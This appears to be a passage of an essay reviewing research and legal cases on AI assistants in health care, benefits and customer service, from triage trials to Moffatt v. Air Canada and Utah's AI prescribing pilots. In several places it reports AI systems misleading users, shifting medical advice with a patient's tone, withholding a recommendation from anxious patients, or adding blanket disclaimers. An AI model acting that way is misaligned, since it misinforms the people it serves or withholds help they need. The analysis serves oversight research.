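The models in the Oxford trial are more than two years old, and current ones know more medicine and ask better questions. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people to compare a language model with ordinary web searches. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

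A dispute about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how much triage results depend on the test format. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians and found that the system recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of this failure rate to exam conditions, such as a ban on asking questions and a forced choice between four letters. When the researchers used more natural messages, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points and every ketoacidosis trial produced the correct recommendation.

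The reply weakens the 52% figure but doesn't answer the question studied in the Oxford trial. A researcher who writes a natural-sounding message has already chosen which symptoms to include. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's experience and a usable description of it. Doctors close that gap by taking a history. In a classic outpatient study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 patients.

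Missing facts also make models less accurate. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 answered 91% of one set of medical questions correctly with full information and 69% with limited information. On two other sets, its accuracy fell by 28 percentage points.

The best evidence that better interviews help comes from Google's *SymptomAI* study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of an assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 27.6% more accurate. A list counted as accurate if its first five entries included the diagnosis the user had received from a clinician.

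The source of the questions made little difference. The two versions that used standard questions from medical training were accurate in 77.5% of cases, and the two that made up their own were accurate in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison relies on 517 of the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis, and their reports may contain mistakes. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was not new. More importantly, the researchers scored the assistant's list, not what people understood or did after reading it. The study therefore offers a way to obtain facts users leave out, but does not show how to get users to take up good suggestions.

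Google's *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a study that offered 5,960 American adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two assistants that led them through preparing for a medical appointment. Clinicians judged the conversations with the two assistants more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about as safe. People who used these assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But they answered the survey straight after the chat, so the results don't show whether their appointments went better.

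Saying less may partly remedy the other loss. *CARE-Bench* (2026) criticises replies that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, because a reader can't tell which to act on. When a description is vague, the best reply may be a few targeted questions with a brief safety warning. The same first message could call for an ambulance if the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, or a snack if the user had skipped a meal and quickly recovered.

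### The cost of a clarifying question

Clarifying questions like those GOV.UK Chat asks can have an unwelcome side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or finding a flat in Chicago. Each task came with three firm requirements. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the recommendation, and the other half got it straight away. For every participant, two of the three recommendations broke one of the requirements.

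People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted faulty recommendations unchanged. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have revealed this change in behavior.

The effect was strongest for mistakes related to what the assistant had asked about. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant could ask whether users wanted to install the lock themselves, follow that preference and still miss the one-week deadline for installation. Participants accepted this kind of mistake more often than mistakes in parts of the task the assistant had not asked about. Similarly, if an assistant asks the carer in Leeds about her pension and uses her answer correctly, she may be less likely to notice that it has confused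 her pay before tax with her pay after tax.

Asking questions can still help users. The experiment kept the number of mistakes the same in both groups, but in practice a good question prevents some. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong without questions and users catch eight, which leaves 12. If questions halve the number of wrong answers to ten and users catch only one, nine are left. But a designer who counts only the improvement in the answers will overestimate the benefit. As a simple precaution, the assistant could list beside its conclusion the facts it has assumed, including those it didn't ask about.

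People tend to overestimate how well they check AI output. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. But in a pilot with 21 people, only six noticed a broken requirement, and one noticed a factual error that contradicted the source.

### Which warnings people act on

The way an answer expresses uncertainty can change what people do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when it was introduced by different phrases.

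| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The paper's percentages listed here are all multiples of four, so there were probably about 25 judgements per phrase, too few to separate "pretty sure" from "fairly sure" but enough to show the larger differences. People treated an unhedged answer much like one from someone who was fairly sure. They almost always rejected an answer that began "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", although "I'm not 100% sure" could literally mean 99% sure.

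A hedge therefore helps only if it appears mainly on wrong answers. If an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right but hedges on all of them, people will discard nearly all of the 80 correct answers along with the 20 wrong ones. If it hedges on only 15 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, people will discard most of the mistakes and lose only about ten correct answers. To hedge this selectively, the system needs some idea of which answers are doubtful, and its wording has to reflect that.

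Whether a system expresses uncertainty in the first person may also matter. According to Zheng and colleagues, earlier work by Kim and colleagues (2024) found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can make people rely less on an answer. Kim and colleagues (2025) later found that explanations could increase reliance, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. Explanations and sources also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. A source link can therefore help people who would check the answer anyway but discourage others from asking for more.

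General warnings have a more mixed record. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students sorted images of tissue for an imaginary disease, and warning them that the AI made mistakes reduced how much of its bias they picked up. The students had one short task and a warning directly relevant to it. Most people who tested GOV.UK Chat understood a similar warning, but they may not have acted on it. The red, amber or green light that doctors saw beside each recommendation was more useful, because it showed them which recommendations to doubt.

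If every answer carries the same warning, readers can't use it to judge which answers are reliable, and they will probably start to skip it. In a study of advice on brain aneurysms, more than 93% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies to anxious patients contained a disclaimer.

Without a usable signal of reliability, people judge an answer by how it sounds. One participant in the Oxford trial explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm. Ten laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. For ChatGPT, laypeople found the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete harder to understand. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that shortening an answer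 to please readers could remove what the physicians valued.

### The same facts from a different patient

An answer's safety also depends on who reads it. "The limit is £204 a week" is enough for a welfare rights adviser, but it could lead an exhausted carer to turn down a raise. A reviewer who doesn't know who the reader is would approve it for both.

Models change their advice according to how a patient sounds, and not always for the better. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) used 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. A hospital team had already decided whether to treat or observe each one. The researchers presented the same medical facts in four ways: as a clinician's summary, in the patient's voice, in the patient's voice with a sentence expressing anxiety about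 treatment, and in the patient's voice with a sentence expressing anxiety about going without it. They ran each version five times on Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Most recommendations stayed the same, but some changed depending on how the case was presented. No model declined to commit to a recommendation when given a clinician's summary, but Claude declined in 13 of 67 cases when the patient was anxious about treatment. ChatGPT recommended coiling, which seals the aneurysm from inside the blood vessel, in 21 cases when a calm patient asked and in 28 when the patient feared going untreated. When anxiety was added, 18 recommendations moved away from the hospital team's decision and ten moved towards it. A split that uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five, so the evidence that anxiety makes the advice worse is weak, though the evidence that it changes the advice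 is stronger.

Presentation changed too. When patients feared going untreated, Gemini opened 85% of its replies with empathy, compared with 40% when they feared treatment. It put its recommendation first in fewer than 5% of replies, down from 30%, and used more confident language than any other model in either anxious version. A frightened patient may find this comforting, but the confident tone hides how finely balanced the decision is.

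### Five ways to fail a caregiver

Family caregivers often ask a practical question and reveal distress in the same message. In *RubRIX*, Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to build a checklist for replies to such messages, starting with caregivers of people with dementia. It has 29 yes-or-no questions in five groups. The replies in the table are invented, though several resemble examples in the paper. They answer a caregiver who writes, "Mum hits out at night and I can't do this any more."

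| Risk | A reply that shows it |
|---|---|
| Inattention | "Aggression is common in dementia. Here are its main causes." |
| Bias and stigma | "At this stage they're like toddlers, so be strict with her." |
| Information inaccuracy | "Skip her tablets from tonight. Stopping them suddenly is harmless." |
| Uncritical affirmation | "You're right, she is doing it to get at you." |
| Epistemic arrogance (unjustified certainty) | "This proves that she has reached the last stage." |

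A groundedness check could pass the first reply because everything it says about the causes might be true. But the check doesn't account for the carer having said she can't go on.

Goel and colleagues collected more than 20,000 posts from caregivers on Reddit and the Alzheimer's Association's forum and had six language models answer them. Another model, GPT-5-nano, checked each answer against the checklist, quoted the evidence for any problem and suggested three improvements. The score is the share of the 29 questions that reveal a problem. After one revision based on these suggestions, risks fell by 45% to 98%, depending on the model and the type of risk. The improvement was most consistent for unjustified certainty and risks involving values, and varied more for inattention and factual mistakes.

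The size of the improvement may be overstated, because GPT-5-nano both recommended the changes and judged the results. A model can learn to satisfy a checklist without helping the carer, although this is less likely here because clinicians who read some of the revised answers also found them better. The score gives every checklist question the same weight, so advice to suddenly stop a medicine counts no more than a cold opening sentence. An organisation could use the checklist as an output guardrail, but checking and rewriting each answer would make the user wait longer. The organisation would also need a rule that sends the most dangerous problems to a person, whatever the total score.

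The role a developer gives a model also affects these risks. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, had three models answer 5,000 dementia caregivers' posts in four roles. "Inform" explains the evidence, "Coach" recommends concrete steps, "Relate" offers reassurance and "Listen" reflects the caregiver's feelings without directing them. For comparison, the models also answered without a role, and with an instruction just to summarise passages from a library on dementia. The table gives average checklist scores for posts that asked only for information, where lower is better.

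| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.055 | 0.305 | 0.232 |
| Summarise retrieved passages | 0.087 | 0.273 | 0.322 |
| Inform | 0.054 | 0.118 | 0.095 |
| Coach | 0.103 | 0.144 | 0.281 |
| Relate | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| Listen | 0.095 | 0.094 | 0.203 |

No role was safest for every model and every type of post. Coaching increased the risks with GPT-4o-mini but more than halved them with Llama, so a developer who changes the model has to test the roles again. The retrieved passages may have been accurate, but a summary of them doesn't respond to the person who asked. These summaries scored worse than answers with no role in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and type of post, although many of the differences were small.

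The 125 people who rated the answers often found the more directive and informative roles more helpful and trustworthy, even where their answers showed more risks on the checklist. The raters may have missed real dangers, as the laypeople in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* perhaps did. But the checklist may penalise clear instructions that a tired caregiver would welcome. The raters came from a general research panel, so the study can't settle this. Following up with caregivers after they had acted on the answers would be a better test.

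### Teaching people what to ask

An alternative is to help users ask better questions. Researchers in Germany tried this with 300 people chosen to resemble the British population (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*). Participants used ChatGPT, Gemini or Mistral's Le Chat to find out about screening for breast or prostate cancer. Their typical message was seven words long. Half first read a short reminder, called the OARS rule, that they needed to know their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how "steady" these were, meaning how likely they were to happen.

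Without the reminder, the answers earned about 17% of the possible points on one standard for health information and 13% on another. Answers earned points for, among other things, giving the benefits and harms in numbers and saying how good the evidence is. The reminder improved the answers but explained only 4% to 5% of the variation in scores, and the answers still fell well short of the standards. Even when the researchers wrote expert questions themselves, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the points.

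The low scores don't mean that over 80% of the information was false. One standard was designed for brochures and websites and gives points for naming the authors and using suitable graphics. The other gives two-thirds of its points for details about particular tests, but the participants were told to ask about screening in general. The models also date from 2024. Still, a person deciding whether to have a screening test needs to know how often it helps and how often it leads to unnecessary treatment, and answers to short questions rarely included those numbers.

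Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that developers could build the rule into the system's instructions, so that people who ignore the reminder would still benefit. They worry that users might then think less about the decision themselves. For a public service, that risk seems worth taking. Someone who types seven words about breast screening should be told its benefits and harms without having to know to ask for them.

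### Objections to tailoring

If the best answer depends on the user, the system has to find out something about the user, which creates problems, most obviously with privacy. To recognise that a carer is exhausted or in debt, an assistant has to collect or infer sensitive facts that she may not want a government department or hospital to keep. It can limit the intrusion by asking only for facts that could change the answer, explaining why it needs them and deleting them afterwards. Under these limits, it could ask about the carer's pension contributions but not permanently label her "vulnerable".

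A system that infers facts instead of asking will also guess wrong. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies*, three people who had never used a chatbot asked it to turn their own words into clinical terms, then used those terms in later messages, hoping for more accurate replies. An assistant that judged expertise by vocabulary could have mistaken these beginners for health professionals. Experience with chatbots is no better guide, since in the German study people with more general experience got better information, but those who used chatbots more often for health questions got worse information.

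Guessing based on age, sex or education also risks stereotyping. An assistant that gives every 80-year-old a simplified answer will patronise a retired pharmacist. It is usually better to offer a choice, such as a short or detailed explanation, and let people change their minds. But following users' preferences can leave an assistant with less information on which to base its advice. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), simulated patients who asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to stay focused could end its questions before it had learned the relevant history. The paper recommends briefly explaining why a question matters and then asking only a few. Real patients might respond differently.

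The most serious objection to tailoring answers is that it can give people unequal information without their knowing. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) put 20 medical questions to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 under three user roles. The chatbots were better at finding the studies that expert reviewers had chosen under some roles than under others. A patient and a doctor may need different explanations of a treatment, but there is no good reason for the patient's answer to rest on weaker evidence.

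Organisations can reduce this risk by keeping the content of an answer the same and varying only its presentation. Every carer with the same pay and expenses should get the same verdict on Carer's Allowance, with the same limit and the same warning about losing the whole payment. The order, vocabulary and amount of explanation can vary. Testers can check this as Narayan and colleagues did, by sending the same facts in several voices and comparing the recommendations. They could, for example, write as an anxious carer and as a calm one, and confirm that both get the same limit.

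## Who is responsible for an answer: Air Canada's chatbot and Utah's prescribing pilots

When an organisation gives someone a wrong answer, the person who believed it usually bears the loss first. British carers had to repay money after relying on unclear guidance, and the client in *Farris* had to wait for new briefs. A small Canadian case about Air Canada's chatbot shows how a tribunal can make the organisation bear that loss instead. Utah has tried to decide who is responsible for an AI system's prescriptions before any patient receives one.

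### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records the exchange.

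In that reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to the airline's page on the subject, which ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The employee said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

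The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the other page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one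 part of a website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms but never supplied their text.

Rivers calculated that Moffatt should have paid $979.48 for both flights and awarded $650.88 in damages. With interest and fees, the total came to $812.02. (The damages seem to be $10 too low. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, but the calculation uses $1,630.36.)

The link gave Moffatt a way to discover the mistake but did not excuse the airline for making it. This matters for any assistant that relies on links as a safeguard. An organisation that can attach a page to an answer can also compare the two before sending the answer. That check would probably have worked here, since the page excluded what the chatbot offered. Where the two conflict, the assistant could show the page's wording instead of its own.

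### How far the decision reaches

*Moffatt* has limited authority. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that the decision does not bind American courts and is interesting partly because the tribunal needed little new law. A better-prepared company might also have produced its contract. The decision mentions no warning beside the chatbot, so it doesn't settle what happens when an organisation repeatedly tells people to check the answers, as GOV.UK Chat does.

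A court in the US state of Georgia gave such warnings considerable weight in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings and the journalist had not believed the story. But that was a defamation case about a general-purpose chatbot, and a customer has much better reason to believe an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares.

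Utah's legislature has taken a position similar to the one in *Moffatt*. A 2024 law established that consumer protection rules still apply when someone uses AI, and a 2025 law confirmed liability for violations involving AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Neither law makes every wrong answer a binding promise, but a chatbot with no power to change a contract can still mislead a customer about the contract's terms.

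Whether a customer can reasonably rely on an answer depends heavily on how the organisation set up the chatbot. The commentary on Mondaq compares a chatbot that gives office hours on a public page with one that greets a customer by name inside her account and states her payment deadline. The official branding suggests that the organisation stands behind the answer. The login and the name suggest that the system has looked at her case, and an invitation to ask about payments suggests that it can answer such questions. A general warning that AI makes mistakes does less to offset these impressions if the answer has no caveats and a person is hard to reach.

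If the carer in Leeds asks a public chatbot about the earnings limit and gets the general rule, she has some reason to check how it applies to her. But if she asks inside a government account that already shows her pay and benefit, and reads "Yes, you can accept the raise", it's hard to see what she should check. The more an organisation personalises its answers, the weaker its case for leaving users to verify them. It could still use personal data and limit its legal risk by stating which figures it used and sending doubtful cases to staff.

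A chatbot can also cause a loss without saying anything false if it treats an important message as ordinary conversation. A bank customer who types "I dispute this transaction" may get an explanation of how disputes work, while the message never reaches the disputes department. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a qualifying spoken or written notice requires the bank to investigate. Whether a chat message qualifies depends on its content, the channel and the bank's procedures. Regulation Z, which covers credit billing, generally requires written notice to a designated address within 60 days, so a message in the lender's own chat may not count.

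The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau listed missed disputes among the risks of bank chatbots in 2023, though it said it was not creating new obligations. Benefits services face the same risk. A carer who must report a pay rise might tell an assistant "I now earn £210 a week" and believe that she has reported it. The assistant's reply would still pass a groundedness check. The assistant needs to either connect her to the staff who record such changes or tell her plainly that she has not yet informed the department.

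### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering AI-issued prescriptions for acne to adults in Utah. Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the app costs $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. Patients photograph their faces from five angles and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne and picks from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It cannot invent a treatment or prescribe pills.

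The guardrails include "hard stops", rules that block a patient or send the case to a doctor. They apply to patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and to those who have severe acne or a known reason to avoid a drug.

Ordinarily, only a licensed clinician may prescribe. Utah's AI office and its licensing division signed an agreement not to enforce certain state rules against the company and its affiliated clinicians for this one service. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the agreement doesn't shield them from liability or change the professional standard of care. Patients can still sue. The company must insure itself against harm from the AI's decisions and cannot broadly disclaim medical liability in its terms of service. A licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription.

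In *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclaims state responsibility for what participating companies do and says that accepting them is not an endorsement. The state also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether the app is a medical device that needed federal permission before the pilot began.

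The physicians' role shrinks as the pilot grows.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | About the next 400 | Physicians review every prescription each week, after the app has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone later | Physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Accounts of this schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The table uses the state's description of the checks and HealthDay's patient numbers.

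### What 100 or 500 cases can reveal

The state says the app can advance only if its choices match the physicians' in at least 95% of cases and it misses no hard stops. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real-world cases. Its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

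A sample of 100 cases gives only a rough measure of agreement. An app that matched physicians 92% of the time would have nearly one chance in five of scoring 95 or more. Measured agreement also depends on how carefully the physicians look. Suppose that 10 of the 100 choices are wrong and a reviewer misses two-thirds of them, as doctors did with the planted errors in drafted replies. The reviewer objects to about three, so measured agreement is 97% and the app passes. If a second physician misses errors independently of the first, together they object to between five and six, and the app narrowly fails. The second physician adds little if both tend to miss the same errors.

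Acne may be easier to judge than those drafts, but automation bias still raises the score that the state uses to justify less review. Nolla could reduce this bias by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the app's choice. If two physicians reviewed each case, this would also show how often doctors agree with each other. Without that figure, it is hard to know whether 95% is good.

The requirement to miss no hard stops is less strict than it sounds. If only three of the first 100 patients should have triggered one, the software could catch all three and still have a true miss rate of more than 60%. Fixed rules are more predictable than this figure suggests if the patient fills in the form correctly. But if a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, neither the software nor a physician reading the same form will stop the prescription.

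Rare harms are even harder to find. The table shows the chance that a harm happens at least once in a given number of patients.

| True rate of the harm | In 100 patients | In 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The pilot would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that affects one in 1,000. Its actual chance of detecting harm is lower than these figures, because physicians in the first stage may intercept a bad prescription before it does harm. Only about 400 of the 500 patients therefore test the app without a prior check. A review of the prescription also won't reveal a skin reaction that starts two weeks later. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients are more likely to find that.

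In the last stage, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including any particular faulty prescription, so the pilot depends mostly on someone reporting the harm. The company must tell the state about a severe reaction or critical failure within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to a physician for approval. This reporting rule is probably a better safeguard against rare harms than the sample, provided that patients recognise and report reactions.

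The numbers alone therefore don't justify the loosening. The stronger argument is that the drugs on the list carry little risk of serious harm. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and pharmacies already sell some of the drugs without a prescription. The difference in risk also explains why Utah demands more from Legion Health, whose AI only renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

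But that argument applies only to the current list. Nolla is exploring birth control, and Fadul hopes to include patients as young as 13. Some contraceptive pills can cause blood clots in rare cases, and a few hundred acne cases without problems provide no evidence about that risk.

Utah's first prescribing pilot had a similar weakness. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The pilot could originally leave its first stage after 250 renewals in total, little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 within each group of medicines and has removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

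Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter in April 2026 urging Utah to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed it. The state kept the pilot going. About three months after launch, physicians were still authorising every renewal and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The lack of reported serious incidents at that stage mainly shows that the AI and the physicians were safe together.

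### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, but probably not an assistant that only explains the rules. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

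Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 requires the conditions that make human review useful, which achieve more than a signature would. The amount of oversight should match the risk, and for most systems a person does not have to approve each output. But awareness of automation bias is probably a weak protection, as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests.

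### A safeguard or someone to blame

Every prescription in Utah's acne pilot will carry a clinician's name, even those that no clinician wrote or read. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) explains that Doctronic's physician also stays listed as the prescriber of renewals in later phases, when the AI decides alone, and that the company and its physicians have accepted liability for problems the AI causes.

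Utah's case for putting a doctor's name on every order is that it makes a professional accountable for it. A doctor who could lose a licence or face a lawsuit has reason to insist on a cautious list of drugs and on hard stops. An injured patient also knows whom to hold responsible, and a pharmacist knows whom to call. These benefits don't require the doctor to read each case.

Critics doubt that the doctor's name means much once the doctor stops reviewing every case. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the American consumer group Public Citizen, objects that human review in staged pilots becomes occasional rather than continuous. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, warns that the person nearest an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its maker. The title compares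 that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Both sides are partly right, because the doctor's power changes from stage to stage. In the first stage, the doctor can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the doctor can only contact a patient who may already be using the cream. In the third, up to nine in ten prescriptions may pass without a doctor reading them, and the doctor can prevent errors in those only by changing the rules. It is fair to hold the doctor responsible for the rules if the doctor can tighten them or pause the app without the company's permission. Otherwise, the company should be responsible.

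Utah's agreements partly address the objection about blame, because the company is also liable and must have insurance or the money to pay. But the professional standard of care hasn't changed, and it is unclear how courts should apply it to a doctor who never saw the patient or the prescription.

Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, so someone with a stake in the company's success helps judge whether the pilot may advance. To offset this, a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. Outside evaluators also examine decision logs and test the guardrails.

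Prescriptions in the acne pilot also carry a label, next to the physician's identification number, that identifies them as AI-initiated. The company must give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional. Without the label, a pharmacist might reasonably assume that the doctor had considered the case. The label gives pharmacists a reason to check more closely and, if something seems wrong, to call before dispensing the medicine.

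## What the cases show about combining the controls and choosing how to answer

No two of these systems combine sources, automatic checks and human review in the same way.

| System | Sources | Guardrails | Human review | User | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw and Lexis assistants | Cases, statutes, commentary | Little disclosed | Only by the lawyer who asked | Lawyers | Real citations that did not support the claim |
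| Filters on Medicaid patients' texts | Past messages with doctors' labels | The filters themselves | A clinician reads flagged messages | Clinic staff | Missed most hazards or flagged most messages |
| AI-drafted replies to patients | The message and parts of the chart | None described | Before release | Patients | Doctors missed two-thirds of planted errors |
| GOV.UK Chat | About 80,000 official pages | On questions and drafts | After release, if flagged | The public | Denied that a childcare scheme had an income limit |
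| CataractBot | Hospital guidance and staff corrections | Instruction to use only retrieved passages | After release, 160 minutes on average | Patients and relatives | Corrections could arrive too late |
| Caddy | GOV.UK and the charity's guidance | None described | Before release, about four minutes | Trained advisers | Supervisors see only what the adviser passes on |
| g-AMIE | The interview and the model's own knowledge | A second agent removes individual advice | Before the patient gets a diagnosis | Patients, played by actors | No urgent advice for a patient with signs of bleeding |
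| Chatbots in the Oxford trial | Mostly the models' own knowledge | None added | None | The public | Users left out symptoms and missed good suggestions |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Not known | Not known | None before the customer relied on it | Customers | Contradicted the page it linked to |
| Nolla's acne app | Photos, a medical form, eight treatments | Hard stops | Before release, then after it | Patients | None reported, but too few patients to reveal rare harms |

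These results don't show which designs work better, because the systems handled different questions for different people, and testers looked harder for failures in some than in others. Several of the failures happened even though a control worked as intended. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right page, g-AMIE's guardrail withheld individual advice, and CataractBot's doctors corrected the answers they rejected. Among these systems, only Caddy has a trained person explain the answer and ask the client questions.

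### Who watches mental health chatbots

Human monitoring may be less common than these cases suggest. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of 21 chatbots for mental health support. Twelve of the developers further trained a model on chosen examples, nine relied on written instructions to the model, and four used retrieval from a curated library.

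The review names only seven chatbots with any human oversight during use. For one of them, ComPeer, this meant that the researchers stayed in touch with participants. Clinicians in Britain's National Health Service monitored conversations with Limbic Care, which patients used alongside group therapy. Clinicians supervised every response from Therabot and stepped in 13 times, for example when it gave medical advice. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring.

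Only two of the studies formally tracked harmful events, and none defined what counted as one, so the chatbots' records are hard to compare. Therabot's 13 interventions are on record because clinicians were reading the conversations. An unmonitored chatbot would have fewer recorded incidents even if it were no safer. Olisaeloka and colleagues say chatbots with several layers of protection seemed to do better than simpler ones. That is plausible, since HopeBot, which relied on instructions to its model, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance. But the comparison is between different chatbots that researchers tested in different ways.

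Some developers may also monitor conversations without reporting it. The review covers published research up to July 2025 and includes few commercial products.

Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that services could afford to have clinicians read every exchange, as Therabot's did. They suggest using classifiers to choose conversations for people to read. The developers of the chatbot Clare R deliberately made its filter flag too much. On Medicaid patients' messages, the filters that caught most hazards also flagged most of the harmless messages, so this approach could leave people with a lot to read.

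### How an error gets past several checks

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A guardrail catches 60 of the wrong answers, leaving 40. If a reviewer then catches half of those, 20 wrong answers reach users.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches the errors the guardrail missed as often as any others. But the guardrail will probably remove the obvious errors, such as an invented fee, and leave the subtle ones, such as a missing condition. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the remaining errors, 32 wrong answers get through instead of 20.

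An organisation could easily overlook this, because testing the reviewer alone would still give a catch rate of 50%. The table uses invented numbers to show how.

| Wrong answers | Guardrail catches | Reviewer working alone would catch | Reach users after both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
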